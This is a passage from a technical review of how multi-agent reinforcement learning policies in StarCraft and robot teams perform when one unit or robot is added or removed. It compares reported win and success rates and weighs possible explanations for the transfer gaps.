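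The policies in this study also had little opportunity to learn a rigid pattern of who shoots whom, because most of them learned to select the whole army and order an attack on part of the screen. The game then picked many of the individual targets. A policy that leaves targeting to the game needs less adjustment when the number of units changes.

Shao, Zhu and Zhao (2018), in *StarCraft Micromanagement with Reinforcement Learning and Curriculum Transfer Learning*, went further and fixed the choice of target in advance. Their Marines learned when to move and attack, but always attacked the weakest enemy in range. Training used a curriculum of increasingly large battles. One policy trained on 5 Marines against 6 Zerglings, then 8 against 10 and 8 against 12, and finally 10 against 13, where it won 97% of battles. Most of the other unit counts they report were therefore part of its training.

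Shao and colleagues also tested their policies in two new battles, but ran no reference policy in either. With 10 Marines against 15 Zerglings, the first policy won 81%, so two more enemies lowered its win rate by 16 points. A second policy, trained on battles up to 20 against 30, won 92.4% at that size and 80.5% at 40 against 60, which has the same ratio. The first policy also won only 80.5% at 5 against 6, although it had trained on that battle and faced fewer Zerglings per Marine than on its final map, so training on several sizes evidently doesn't guarantee equal skill at all of them. It may have lost some of its skill in small battles while learning the larger ones.

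In *RODE*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2020) tested transfer on SMAC itself. Their method groups actions with similar effects into roles and teaches the agents which role to adopt. They trained it on 6 Zealots against 24 Zerglings and showed each agent only its nearest 5 teammates and 24 enemies, so that the observation kept its length in larger battles. Each added enemy still introduces an attack action that the policy has never used, so they collected samples from the new battle, trained the part of the network that represents the effects of actions, and matched each new action to similar old ones. The policy itself received no further training, but the training on new samples means this is not quite zero-shot transfer.

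With 18 agents instead of 6, the team won 50% of its battles. The project page for *RODE* shows replays of 18 Zealots against 36 Zerglings, presumably the same battle. If so, each Zealot faced two Zerglings instead of four, which should make winning much easier. Wang and colleagues trained no reference policy at the larger size. If one had won nearly every battle, the 50% win rate would mean a large transfer gap.

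## Robot teams of five with one member added or removed

Cooperative robot tasks have no enemy, so adding a robot doesn't change the balance of strength as an extra unit does in a battle. In *Learning Transferable Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Teams* (2019), Agarwal, Kumar and Sycara trained simulated teams of five robots on three such tasks, then tested them with two to eight members without retraining. With a sixth robot, the outcome ranged from no loss to failure in two-thirds of attempts, depending on the task and how far the robots could communicate.

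### Three tasks and one network

The robots accelerate and brake on a flat square two units wide, and each attempt lasts up to 50 time steps. In the coverage task, there are as many landmarks as robots, and each robot has to reach a different one. Landmarks aren't assigned at the start, so the team must decide which robot goes to which. In the formation task, the robots have to form a regular polygon around a single landmark, such as a pentagon for five robots or a hexagon for six. In the line task, they have to spread out evenly between two landmarks.

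All the robots run copies of one entity-based network, which accepts any number of teammates and landmarks. Each robot observes its own position and velocity and the positions of the landmarks, but gets information about its teammates only through messages. The network assigns a weight to each incoming message and takes the weighted average, which has the same length for any number of senders. After three rounds of messages, the network picks an action.

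As in Usunier and colleagues' network, an average doesn't directly show how many inputs went into it. The robots' network could learn to estimate the team size from differences between the messages, but this would help little during training, when every team has five robots.

Agarwal and colleagues tested two communication settings. With unrestricted communication, every robot receives messages from all the others. With restricted communication, it receives them only from robots less than one unit away, which is half the width of the square.

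### Success rates from two to eight robots

The policies below trained only with five robots. The figures are the percentages of attempts in which the team achieved its objective.

| Task | Communication | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (training size) | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Unrestricted | 89 | 95 | 93 | 98 | 83 | 65 | 41 |
| Coverage | Restricted | 84 | 92 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 95 | 74 |
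| Formation | Unrestricted | 1 | 9 | 98 | 100 | 91 | 21 | 1 |
| Formation | Restricted | 1 | 68 | 99 | 99 | 34 | 30 | 8 |
| Line | Unrestricted | 0 | 0 | 57 | 99 | 81 | 45 | 16 |
| Line | Restricted | 0 | 16 | 76 | 99 | 45 | 16 | 8 |

With restricted communication, adding a sixth robot cuts formation success from 99% to 34% and line success from 99% to 45%, while coverage stays at 99%. With unrestricted communication, formation and line success fall much less. Removing a robot barely lowers formation success in either setting, but it does lower line success.

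*Learning Transferable Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Team*, a shorter version of the study by Agarwal, Kumar and colleagues (2020), repeats each test ten times. Both versions also report results for teams trained with six robots from the start, which can serve as a baseline for comparison.

| Six robots | Communication | Trained with five, 2019 test | Trained with five, 2020 tests | Trained with six |
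|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Unrestricted | 83% | 98.8% | 93% |
| Coverage | Restricted | 99% | 99.3% | 5% |
| Formation | Unrestricted | 91% | 93.0% | 100% |
| Formation | Restricted | 34% | 35.9% | 100% |
| Line | Unrestricted | 81% | 95.1% | 100% |
| Line | Restricted | 45% | 43.1% | 100% |

Six robots can learn to form a hexagon or a line every time, so neither task is too hard for them. In the 2020 figures, the transfer gap is 64 points for the hexagon and 57 for the line when communication is restricted, but only 7 and 5 points when it is unrestricted.

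In coverage with restricted communication, the policy learned with five robots and transferred to six beat the policy trained with six by 94 points. The team trained with six almost always failed.

For formation and line with restricted communication, the ten results probably come from repeated tests of the same policy rather than ten training runs, because they vary about as much as chance would produce if one fixed policy made 100 attempts each time. The unrestricted coverage and line results rose by 14 to 16 points between the two versions, too much for chance, so those policies probably came from new training runs. If so, two policies trained in the same way can transfer quite differently, and the steep falls to 34% and 45% may each come from a single training run.

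### Why a sixth robot disrupts a formation more than coverage

One plausible explanation is that formation and line require every robot to move to a different position when the team size changes, whereas coverage does not. In coverage, a sixth robot comes with a sixth landmark, and the first five landmarks are still valid destinations. A rule such as "go to a landmark that no teammate is heading for" works for any number of robots. Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Local-Canonicalization Equivariant Graph Neural Networks for Sample-Efficient and Generalizable Swarm Robot Control*, also report that their policies, including those for a similar coverage task, transfer to new team sizes without retraining.

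When a formation grows from five robots to six, the angle between neighbours, measured from the landmark, shrinks from 72 degrees to 60. Farama's *Simple Formation*, a later version of the task, uses a circle with a radius of 0.5 units, on which the distance between neighbours falls from 0.59 units to 0.50. It counts a robot as in place if it is within 0.05 units of its target. If a sixth robot drives into a gap in a perfect pentagon, one of the original five can stay where it is, but to form a regular hexagon two must move 0.10 units and the other two 0.21, about two and four times the permitted error.

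The line changes less. If the end robots stand on the landmarks, they can stay there when a sixth robot arrives. The spacing shrinks from a quarter of the line's length to a fifth, and the other three robots have to move by 5%, 10% and 5% of that length.

This explanation doesn't fit the results for teams of four, which succeeded in 98% to 99% of formation attempts in the 2019 tests even though removing a robot changes the positions just as much. If one robot leaves a perfect pentagon, the remaining four have to move by 0.08 or 0.23 units to form a square. The policies therefore hadn't simply memorised a pentagon. They may have learned something more flexible, such as moving away from the nearest teammates until the gaps are even.

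The communication range clearly matters, because adding the same sixth robot lowers formation performance by 6 points when communication is unrestricted and by 62 when it is restricted. A short range can make some formations impossible. In *Strictly-Local Multi-Agent Formation Control via BC-Anchored Reinforcement Learning*, Cai (2026) trained separate policies for teams of 10, 21 and 28 robots, all with a range of 180 millimetres. The team of 10 formed circles reliably, but the larger teams couldn't close their rings, which were too large relative to the range.

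That can't be the problem for Agarwal and colleagues' robots, since teams trained with six robots formed hexagons every time with the same restricted range. On a circle of fixed size, a sixth robot also brings neighbours closer together. If the circle has a radius of 0.5, opposite robots are exactly one unit apart in both a hexagon and a square, so their connection could be intermittent in either shape, but teams of four did fine.

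Another possible explanation is that, when the restricted policy is trained, some of a robot's four teammates are often out of range. The robot then receives fewer than four messages, as it would in a smaller team, but it never receives messages from five teammates. This would explain why, in the 2020 tests, teams of three formed a triangle in 72% of attempts with the restricted policy and in only 6% with the unrestricted one. It doesn't explain why the unrestricted policy, which always received messages from exactly four teammates in training, works so well with five. Agarwal and colleagues didn't test any of these explanations, so the reason for the steep fall with restricted communication remains open.

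### An impressive result or a brittle one

Agarwal and colleagues call the success rates without retraining "impressive". They compared their method with five others that were trained with six robots. Those five failed every attempt at all three tasks, even though their robots could observe every teammate. In comparison, even a 34% success rate is good for a policy that had never trained with six robots.

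The scoring is also strict, because an attempt fails if even one robot is out of place. If each of six robots independently ended up in the right place 84% of the time, the team would succeed in about 35% of attempts. This estimate is rough because the robots don't act independently, but a 34% success rate could include many near misses.

When a sixth robot is added, the formation policy trained with five fails to form a hexagon two times in three, whereas a policy trained with six would not fail. This failure occurs with restricted communication, which Agarwal and colleagues consider the practical setting because real robots can usually communicate only over a limited distance. With restricted communication, the formation and line policies are brittle to one extra member, regardless of how they compare with weaker methods. The coverage policy is not brittle to adding or removing one robot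 in the same setting.

Later results suggest that the losses in formation and line are avoidable. *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Intelligent Information Aggregation* (2022) tests another graph network on its own versions of the same tasks. A policy trained with three robots succeeded with seven in 99% of coverage attempts and in all formation and line attempts. A reference policy trained with seven robots succeeded in every attempt on all three tasks, so the largest transfer gap was one percentage point. The two studies may judge success differently, but the second result makes it hard to blame the losses on the tasks alone. Although the task determines how much the right behaviour changes with team size, a policy's ability to make that change depends on its network and training.

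The 2022 paper also includes a task in which each robot has its own preassigned destination, so the right behaviour hardly depends on team size. With a policy trained on three robots, all the robots in a team of 15 reached their destinations in every test. Each robot had about three times as many collisions as in a team of three, but a policy trained with ten robots did little better in a team of 15.

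### Retraining in larger teams

Agarwal and colleagues also trained policies on teams that grew from three robots to five, seven and then ten, adding robots each time the success rate reached 85%. With restricted communication, the formation policy reached a 95% success rate with seven robots after 200 updates, fewer than the 300 it had needed to learn the task with three. Without retraining, the policy trained with five robots succeeded only about 30% of the time with seven, so brief retraining recovered most of the lost performance.

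The line policy took much longer, reaching 88% with seven robots after 3,450 updates, more than it had needed for three and five robots combined. At 4,096 time steps per update, that is about 14 million steps, compared with 0.8 million for the formation policy. The curriculum skips teams of six, and adding one robot instead of two might need less retraining.

Training on several team sizes can also remove the need for retraining. In *TeamHOI* (2026), simulated figures carry a table together. A single policy almost always succeeds with any team of two to eight when the table has its normal weight. *TeamHOI* also reports generally robust results with teams of 12 and 16, larger than any in training.

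### A fifth robot that collects objects

The object-collection experiments by Takahagi and colleagues showed losses at the low end of the range. A team of five using a policy copied from a team of four earned 3.6% less reward than a five-agent team trained from scratch, and roughly 13% less than the stronger reference that had further training.

Adding or removing one agent does little harm in this game because each agent earns points on its own, without needing a teammate to be in a particular place. The grid of 49 by 25 cells holds 80 objects, and a new object appears whenever one disappears, so five agents always have as many objects available as four.

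The policy's observations also change little when a fifth agent joins. An agent sees only the 7 by 7 cells around it. If the team were spread evenly over the grid, a given teammate would be in view about 4% of the time. All nearby teammates appear in a single layer of the observation, so adding a fifth agent requires no new input.

Each agent also receives a map of the region where it should work and a second map that adds up its teammates' regions. In the five-agent tests, the second map contains cells with a value of 4, but the highest possible value in training was 3. The small loss in performance suggests that the policy still works with this unfamiliar value. The maps also help the agents coordinate, because an agent with no specific region can use them to work where its teammates are not.

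The percentage makes the transfer look better than it was, because the reward could hardly have fallen much further. Four copies of the policy earned 131.5 points, so even if the fifth had contributed nothing and stayed out of the way, the team would have earned only about 10% less than the five-agent baseline. The fifth copy added 8.8 points, far less than the average of about 33 for each of the other four. In a formation, by contrast, a single useless robot makes the whole attempt fail.

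Copying a policy does more harm in some other tasks. *Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) copied policies from two other methods into teams of different sizes, in tasks including navigation and football. The copied policies' performance stagnated or fell, while the paper's own method, which uses one network to generate a separate policy for each agent, remained stable as the team size changed.

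## Networks that have no place for an extra unit

The team of simulated robots in Agarwal and colleagues' study could add a sixth member because its network accepts any number of teammates. The standard networks for SMAC accept only a fixed number of units. A policy trained with 8 Marines against 8 has no output for shooting a ninth enemy, so its team can't beat 9 Marines.

### Counting inputs and outputs

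A SMAC agent has six actions that stay the same in every battle, plus one attack action for each enemy. Lee and colleagues list 14 actions for a battle of 8 Marines against 8, so a ninth enemy requires a fifteenth action.

The observation also grows as units are added. *SMAClite* (Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht, 2023), which reproduces SMAC without the game engine, describes its layout. Four numbers show whether the Marine can move in each direction. Each enemy adds five more: whether the Marine can attack it, its distance, two coordinates and its health. Each teammate also adds five, and the last number is the Marine's own health. At 8 against 8 this makes 4 + 8 × 5 + 7 × 5 + 1 = 80 numbers.

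QMIX also has a central network, which combines the agents' values during training. As Iqbal, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2020) point out in *Randomized Entity-wise Factorization for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, QMIX relies on fixed unit counts in the input to each agent's network, in the full battle state from which it generates the central network's weights, and in the number of agent values that the central network combines. For Marines, the state contains four numbers per allied unit, three per enemy, and a record of each agent's last action with one entry per possible action. At 8 against 8, each agent has 14 possible actions, so the state contains 8 × 4 + 8 × 3 + 8 × 14 = 168 numbers.

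| Battle | Actions per agent | Numbers in the observation | Numbers in the full state | Agent values to combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 against 8 | 14 | 80 | 168 | 8 |
| 8 against 9 | 15 | 85 | 179 | 8 |
| 9 against 8 | 14 | 85 | 186 | 9 |

Adding either one enemy or one teammate lengthens the observation to 85 numbers, but the layout differs. Positions 45 to 49 describe the ninth enemy in the first case and the agent's first teammate in the second. A network can therefore receive an observation of the right length and still process a teammate's numbers as an enemy's, or the reverse.

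A zero-shot test uses only the agents' own networks, but the central network is an obstacle to further training at the new size.

If the sizes don't match, the program normally stops with an error before the battle begins. That is different from losing, so it shouldn't be reported as a win rate of 0%.

Fixed-size networks handle a missing unit better than an extra one. SMAC sets a dead unit's numbers in the observation to zero, so training already includes observations with empty slots. A policy trained with 8 units against 9 can therefore run with 8 against 8 if the ninth enemy's numbers stay at zero.

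### Empty slots and unfamiliar identity numbers

The simplest fix is to build the network for the largest battle and fill the unused slots with zeros. *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026) pads every SMAC map to the size of 27m_vs_30m. For Marines, the network then has 285 inputs and 36 actions, but a battle of 8 against 8 uses only 80 of the inputs and 14 of the actions. According to the paper, the extra inputs are distractors and can slow learning.

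Padding lets the policy run against a ninth enemy, but the policy doesn't learn how to respond to one. During training, the change to a weight on an input is proportional to the input, so if the ninth enemy's slot always contains zeros, its weights keep their random starting values. When a ninth Marine appears, its position and health pass through these random weights and can disturb the scores of every action, including those that worked well before. If the training method also shrinks all weights towards zero, the ninth enemy would instead have almost no effect on the agent's choices.

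The output has a similar problem. SMAC marks an attack on an absent enemy as unavailable, so the agents never try it in training, and training never corrects its score. Against nine enemies, the agents may shoot the ninth at every opportunity or never shoot it, in which case they can't win.

Shuffling the units among the slots at the start of each training battle would give every slot some training, even with only eight enemies on the field. The network would still not have been trained with nine slots occupied at once, but that is a milder change than processing a unit with random weights. Another workaround is to withhold the ninth enemy's data until another enemy dies and frees a slot, but until then the agents would have no information about an enemy that may be shooting at them.

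Adding teammates causes another problem when the agents use identity numbers. On the map with 3 Marines on each side, Chai and colleagues extend the basic observation from 30 numbers to 42 by adding nine for the agent's last action and three for its identity. Each agent has its own identity input, so a fourth Marine needs an input that doesn't exist or, with padding, one whose weights are untrained.

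Giving the added agent an existing identity number avoids the untrained weights but may duplicate a role. If agent 3 has learned to go around the left side, a second agent 3 may follow it there. Teams can learn successful routines tied to identity, as Ellis and colleagues showed with policies that received only the time step and an identity number. Removing the identity numbers makes the network easier to extend, but then two agents with the same observations have no basis for choosing different actions.

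### Scoring an enemy from its own features

An entity-based network avoids fixed slots by describing each unit in a separate row of numbers. Like Usunier and colleagues' network, it processes every row with the same weights and combines the results into a summary of fixed length. It then uses the summary and a memory of earlier time steps to calculate scores for moving and stopping.

Attack actions need a different kind of output: one score per enemy, which the network calculates from the summary and that enemy's own features. With nine enemies, it repeats the calculation nine times with the same weights. If it has learned that a nearby, nearly dead Marine is a good target, it can apply this to the ninth Marine as readily as to the first.

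UNMAS, the method by Chai and colleagues, already scored attacks this way. One part of its network handles movement and the agent's memory. Another part processes five numbers about one enemy at a time. It joins the result to a summary from the first part and outputs the value of attacking that enemy. When an enemy dies, the network calculates one value fewer.

Chai and colleagues tested how much the summary matters by removing it, so that the value of an attack depended only on the target's current features. The win rate fell far below that of the full method on 3s5z, 5m_vs_6m and 3s5z_vs_3s6z. Judging an attack evidently requires information about the rest of the battle as well as the target's health and distance.

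However, UNMAS still has no room for more enemies than it was trained with. On the 3 against 3 map, the part that handles movement takes a fixed 42 inputs, including five for each of the three enemies. Chai and colleagues designed the network to handle units dying during a battle and tested it only on the maps it had trained on.

REFIL, the method by Iqbal and colleagues, has the opposite limitation. It accepts any number of units as input and can adjust its central network to the number of agents. But its attack actions refer to numbered enemy tags, and there are only as many tags as the largest number of enemies in any of the battles. If that number is eight, the network could take a ninth enemy as input but would have no action for attacking it. To handle an extra enemy, a policy needs room for it in both the input and the set of attacks.

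REFIL is also meant to teach the agents which units they can disregard. In each training battle, it randomly divides all the units into two groups. It estimates each agent's value once from the units in that agent's group and once from the units in the other group, then combines the estimates. Half of the training objective uses these combined estimates, and the other half uses the whole battle as usual.

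In battles with equal teams of three to eight units, this worked better than the same attention-based network without the random groups. Training on random groups alone taught the agents nothing useful, probably because they still face the whole battle when they play. Iqbal and colleagues also tried a small game with eight agents, in which they knew exactly which teammates mattered to each agent. Random groups significantly improved performance in this game, but giving the network the correct groups alone did not. Random groups let the network practise with many combinations of units, but a group is never larger than the whole battle, so the network gets more practice with missing units than with extra ones.

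### How much one more unit dilutes attention

The effect of an extra unit on the summary depends on how the network combines the rows. Suppose eight similar enemies each contribute 1. Their sum is 8, and a ninth enemy raises it to 9, a value the rest of the network may never have received in training. The average stays at 1, which is familiar from training but doesn't reflect the extra enemy.

The same choice arises in the central network. VDN, a simpler relative of QMIX, adds up the agents' values. SMAC scales its rewards so that a victory earns a total of about 20 regardless of the number of enemies. If eight agents' values add up to 20, nine similar values add up to 22.5, and further training has to correct the difference. UNMAS avoids this error by dividing its weighted sum by the number of living agents.

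Attention is a weighted average in which the network calculates the weights. The agent's row produces a vector called a query, and every unit's row produces a key and a value. Multiplying the query by a unit's key and dividing by a constant gives that unit a score s. The weight of unit j is then

w_j = exp(s_j) / (exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + … + exp(s_n))

The summary is the weighted sum of the units' value vectors. If the agent can't observe a unit, the network sets that unit's score to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero.

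Suppose one important unit has a score of 2 and all the others have a score of 0. Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(0) is 1, the important unit's weight among 10 units is 7.39 / (7.39 + 9) = 0.45. With more unimportant units, its weight falls as follows:

| Units in total | Weight of the important unit under attention | Weight under a plain average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 11 | 0.42 | 0.09 |
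| 20 | 0.28 | 0.05 |

Adding one unit lowers the important unit's weight by only about 6%, and doubling the number of units lowers it by less than half. If the important unit's score were 5, its weight would be about 0.94 with 10 or 11 units. This dilution is gradual, so it can't by itself explain why a policy would collapse when one unit joins the battle.

A newcomer with a high score has a much larger effect. If the eleventh unit also scores 2, the original unit's weight drops from 0.45 to 0.31. If it scores 4, the original unit's weight drops to 0.10 and the newcomer's is 0.77. This may be right, for example when the newcomer is the closest enemy, but it can also make the summary unlike any that occurred in training. Even small changes in the weights can change the agent's choice when two actions have nearly equal scores, because the agent picks the action with the higher score.

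Attention has advantages besides accepting any number of units. When Iqbal and colleagues replaced it with a plain average over the units in their StarCraft II battles, the policies performed poorly. They performed slightly worse with a maximum instead of an average.

### Random ranks for identical agents

Without identity numbers, agents can behave identically when they ought to differ. Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, study this problem with a game in which two players each choose one of two actions and earn a reward only if their choices differ. Players that run the same deterministic policy on the same observation always choose the same action and fail, whereas players that choose at random succeed half the time.

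The proposed remedy, Diamond Attention, gives each agent a new random number between 0 and 1 at every time step. The agents broadcast these numbers, which rank them from highest to lowest. Each agent's attention then leaves out the teammates ranked below it, so the lowest-ranked agent attends to all its teammates and the highest-ranked agent attends to none. Every agent can still attend to enemies, landmarks and other parts of the task. Because their ranks differ, agents with identical observations can choose different actions without permanent identity numbers.

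Patil and colleagues trained policies for a game in which all players must choose different actions. The policies succeeded every time when trained and tested with two players and two actions, or with three players and three actions. But when a policy trained with two players and three actions was tested with three players, its success rate was 0%. Random choices would have succeeded 22% of the time.

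Adding a single agent therefore produces a transfer gap of 100 points, even though the network accepts the extra agent without difficulty. This is probably because two players need only two of the three actions. If the higher-ranked player always takes one and the lower-ranked player another, training gives them no reason to use the third. A third player then has to collide with one of the others.

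By contrast, Patil and colleagues report that in a coverage task like the one Agarwal and colleagues used, a policy trained with four agents performed close to the optimum with two to eight agents. They did not compare it with policies trained at the other team sizes.

### From five units to eight

Patil and colleagues also trained policies on the SMAC map 2s3z, where 2 Stalkers and 3 Zealots fight an identical army, and tested them on 3s5z. Both maps have the same two unit types, so each unit's description stays the same length, but the number of actions rises from 11 to 14. Besides QMIX and MAPPO, they tested IPPO, which trains each agent with its own value estimate, and MAT, in which agents choose their actions one after another.

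| Method | 2s3z (training map) | 3s5z (no further training) |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 100% | not run |
| IPPO | 100% | not run |
| QMIX | 100% | not run |
| MAT | 100% | not run |
| Diamond Attention | 83.2% | 49.7% |
| Diamond Attention without ranks | 100% | 0% |
| Diamond Attention with dropout instead of ranks | 100% | 0% |

The first four methods have no result on the larger map because Patil and colleagues didn't adapt them to its additional actions. They gave only the three versions of their own network a new output layer that adjusts to the number of enemies. In the introduction, they describe all the baselines as failing at this transfer, but the table doesn't show how a padded version of MAPPO or QMIX would have done. The comparison also omits UPDeT, an earlier attention-based method that they credit with handling different team sizes.

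The results for the three versions of Diamond Attention are more informative. All three can accept the larger armies and attack every enemy, yet the two without ranks won every battle in training and lost every battle with the larger armies. Both sides grew equally, so being outnumbered doesn't explain the losses. The difficulty of the map doesn't explain them either, because Michalski and colleagues trained a team with VDN directly on 3s5z in the same simulator, and it reached an average return of 20, roughly what a team earns for killing every enemy and winning. If a reference policy can win nearly every battle, the transfer gap is close to 100 percentage points without the ranks and about 50 with them.

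Patil and colleagues conclude that the random ranking itself makes the coordination transferable. Dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, didn't help, so noise alone isn't enough. But breaking ties between identical agents may be only part of the reason ranking helps, since agents rarely have identical observations in a battle. Stalkers differ from Zealots, and units of the same type stand in different places. In a food-collecting task where new food kept appearing at random locations, the version without ranks did about as well as the full method.

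The ranks could also help by varying how many teammates each agent takes into account. In a team of five, an agent is equally likely to have zero, one, two, three or four higher-ranked teammates. In a team of eight it has zero to seven, so at the start of a battle the number is within the range seen in training five times out of eight. Without ranks, every agent has to consider seven teammates instead of four. Dropout also hides some information during training, but it is normally switched off afterwards, so each agent would then consider all seven. Patil and colleagues didn't test this explanation separately.

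On the training map, the win rate was 17 points lower with the ranks. Patil and colleagues suggest that the ranks pushed training toward a more general solution. They don't report how many training runs produced these win rates or how much the results varied. The method also requires the agents to exchange random numbers at every time step, a form of communication that standard SMAC agents don't have. Each army grew by three units, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of adding a single Stalker or Zealot.

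All these battles took place in SMAClite, the simplified simulator by Michalski and colleagues. Its attacks take effect instantly, without the animations that give a unit in StarCraft II time to dodge. SMAClite also uses a different method for moving units around each other, and in one map its Zerglings were worse at surrounding Zealots than in StarCraft II.

The enemy's simple behaviour is probably less of a problem. In SMAClite, the enemies advance towards a fixed point and attack whatever they meet, and Michalski and colleagues found that SMAC's enemies do much the same. On three SMAC maps, the enemies behaved the same when the built-in AI's difficulty level was changed or the AI was removed, because the units were following an attack order in the map file.

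Michalski and colleagues also moved the VDN team from SMAClite to the original SMAC without further training. On 3s5z, with eight units on each side in both simulators, its average return fell from 20 to 8.96. Since changing only the simulator caused this drop, Diamond Attention's 49.7% can't be taken as an estimate of its win rate in StarCraft II.

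## Battles in which both sides are trained

Most of the StarCraft teams described so far fought scripted opponents. An opponent that learns can adapt to a team's weaknesses, which could make the team either more or less dependent on equal numbers.

Here, an "adversarial policy" is one trained to win for the opposing team, usually while the first team is still learning. In this field, the term can also mean a policy trained against one victim whose policy stays frozen. Such a policy only has to find that victim's weaknesses and may play badly against anyone else. The two overlap in practice. A standard SMAC team, for example, trains only against the built-in AI, which never changes, so part of the team's skill may come from exploiting that AI.

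### One extra Marine for the weakest algorithm

In *StarCraft+*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) modified SMAC so that learning algorithms can control both sides. They matched eight algorithms, including QMIX and VDN, against each other. They trained both teams in each pairing for 10 million time steps and repeated this five times.

Eight algorithms each fought all the others and a copy of themselves on seven maps with evenly matched sides of 3 to 25 units. Win rates kept fluctuating as each side adapted to the other, whereas many algorithms win nearly 100% of their battles against the built-in AI. DOP, a method that adjusts the agents' policies directly, led on four maps for most of the training, and QMIX led on two. COMA, an older method of the same general type as DOP, did worst overall. The algorithms performed similarly with 3 Marines a side, but the gaps between them were much larger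 with 8 or 25.

Li and colleagues then gave COMA six Marines and had the algorithms fight it with five. All of them, including DOP, nearly failed, and only QMIX made occasional slight progress late in training. No algorithm's total reward rose above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Li and colleagues conclude that the algorithms are extremely sensitive to small differences in troops and lack "scalability in the troop layout". The experiment doesn't support the second claim, because the five-Marine teams had trained against six from the start. Their policies are the kind that would normally serve as the reference for measuring transfer, and they failed. A policy transferred from 5 against 5 could hardly have done worse, so its transfer gap would have been close to zero.

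Lanchester's square law offers a simpler explanation, because it implies that the five need a 44% advantage in effectiveness. A team can gain that advantage over the built-in AI by learning its script, since Michalski and colleagues found that SMAC's enemies follow one fixed attack order. COMA keeps learning, and whenever it handles its Marines better, the five have to improve to keep up. DOP may control Marines better than COMA and still fall short of the 44%. When COMA fights COMA, there is no reason to expect the smaller side to control its Marines better.

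Li and colleagues also remark that nine Marines can't beat ten in StarCraft II. Under the square law, this is true if both sides are equally well controlled, and the ten win with about 4.4 survivors. But it isn't true in general, since trained teams regularly beat the built-in AI on 5m_vs_6m, where the disadvantage is larger.

It is hard to tell how much of the failure the sixth Marine caused, because the seven even maps don't include 5 against 5 and COMA was the only algorithm that received an extra unit. COMA's last place is also based on an average over maps with very different units, so COMA may be less weak with a few Marines.

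As a remedy, Li and colleagues suggest "rescheduling" the reward function. They don't say what the new amounts should be or when they should change, and they report no experiment with such a reward, so there is no evidence it would have helped the five Marines. Their environment's reward already differs from SMAC's in that it subtracts points for damage and deaths on a team's own side and penalizes defeats and draws, but these rules were the same in even and uneven battles.

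An older reward formula shows what an adjustment for unequal numbers could look like. Shao and colleagues multiplied the penalty for each hit point a team loses by

ρ = total hit points of the enemy / total hit points of the team

For five Marines against six, ρ is 1.2. With this factor, the penalty for losing the entire team equals the enemy's total hit points, whatever the numbers on each side. Shao and colleagues consider the factor necessary when the armies differ. It increases the penalty for the five Marines' losses, which might encourage more careful play, but it doesn't give them more firepower.

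### Uneven battles against opponents that have stopped learning

In a second set of experiments by Li and colleagues, only one team learned. In each battle it faced an opponent chosen at random from the built-in AI and trained versions of the eight algorithms. Training lasted 2 million steps. DOP reached an average win rate of about 80% over ten maps.

Three of the ten maps were uneven, and no algorithm did as well on them as on the even maps. On 5m_vs_6m, none won more than 50% of its battles. 10m_vs_11m was easier, as the square law predicts. The third map, MMM2, sets 10 units against 12, the same ratio as 5 against 6. Both armies have a Medivac, a flying unit that heals, and the enemy has one more Marine and one more Marauder, a heavier infantry unit. DOP and VDN outperformed the other algorithms there. Li and colleagues suggest that a larger and more varied army gives more opportunities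 for clever tactics.

Five Marines nearly always lose to six that are still learning, win less than half of their battles against a mixture of fixed opponents, and can win more than 90% against the built-in AI. One would expect this order if good control makes up for a missing Marine only when the enemy plays badly. However, the comparison is loose because the algorithms and the length of training differ.

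Training against other algorithms seemed to produce better teams. On 5m_vs_6m, 10m_vs_11m and the map with 8 Marines a side, DOP and QMIX learned to beat the built-in AI faster when they trained against all nine opponents than when they trained against the built-in AI alone. The built-in AI was one of the nine, so this didn't test them against an unfamiliar opponent. Li and colleagues also had teams trained against other algorithms fight teams trained only against the built-in AI. The teams trained against other algorithms won more often, and those whose opponents had kept learning did slightly better than those trained against the fixed nine. None of these experiments changed the unit counts between training and testing, so the results concern changes of opponent rather than team size.

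### Self-play on even maps

In an earlier study, *Value-based CTDE Methods in Symmetric Two-team Markov Game*, Leroy, Pisane and Ernst (2022) compared ways of choosing the training opponent. They built a competitive version of SMAC and used two maps with equal teams, one with 3 Marines a side and the other with 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots a side.

Leroy and colleagues used QMIX and two related methods to train 210 teams per map, each on 10 million samples. Some teams trained against a script that walks to the other side's starting point and shoots the nearest enemy in range. Others trained in self-play, where the same policy controls both armies, so the opponent improves at the same speed. The rest trained in populations of five, in which each team fought itself or one of the other four while all five were learning.

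Every team played every other team 20 times and received an Elo score, the rating used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The highest scores mostly went to teams from populations, although teams from the same population could differ a lot. Teams trained by self-play came second. Teams trained against the script did worst, and the other two groups won more than 60% of their battles against them on average.

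The script outscored every trained team on the larger map. On the map with 3 Marines, most teams outscored the script, and those that had trained against it were the best at beating it. These teams did worse against other opponents, even though every battle was 3 against 3.

Leroy and colleagues leave uneven battles to future work. On an even map, one network can play either side, which makes self-play simple. On 5m_vs_6m, the two sides have different numbers of actions and different observation layouts. A fixed-size network therefore can't simply switch sides, though an entity-based one could.

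*AI and Wargaming* (2020) points out that when two sides have different capabilities and goals, a policy learned for one side is a poor substitute for a policy learned for the other. One extra Marine is a mild case of this, but the best plan for six Marines may still differ from the best plan for five.

Self-play can also go wrong when the sides are equal. In *ToriLLE* (2018), which covers a one-on-one fighting game, self-play led to a strategy that worked only if the opponent made exactly the same moves. Player 1 also often won regardless of which policy controlled it, even when the same policy controlled both fighters. A test with an extra unit should therefore run each policy on both sides of the map, because an advantage of position could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of team size.

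### Changing the enemy's tactics but not its numbers

When COMA trains with six Marines, it can develop tactics suited to that number. The team of five then faces an enemy that is larger and also behaves differently. Measuring the effect of tactics alone requires changing the enemy's behaviour while keeping the numbers fixed.

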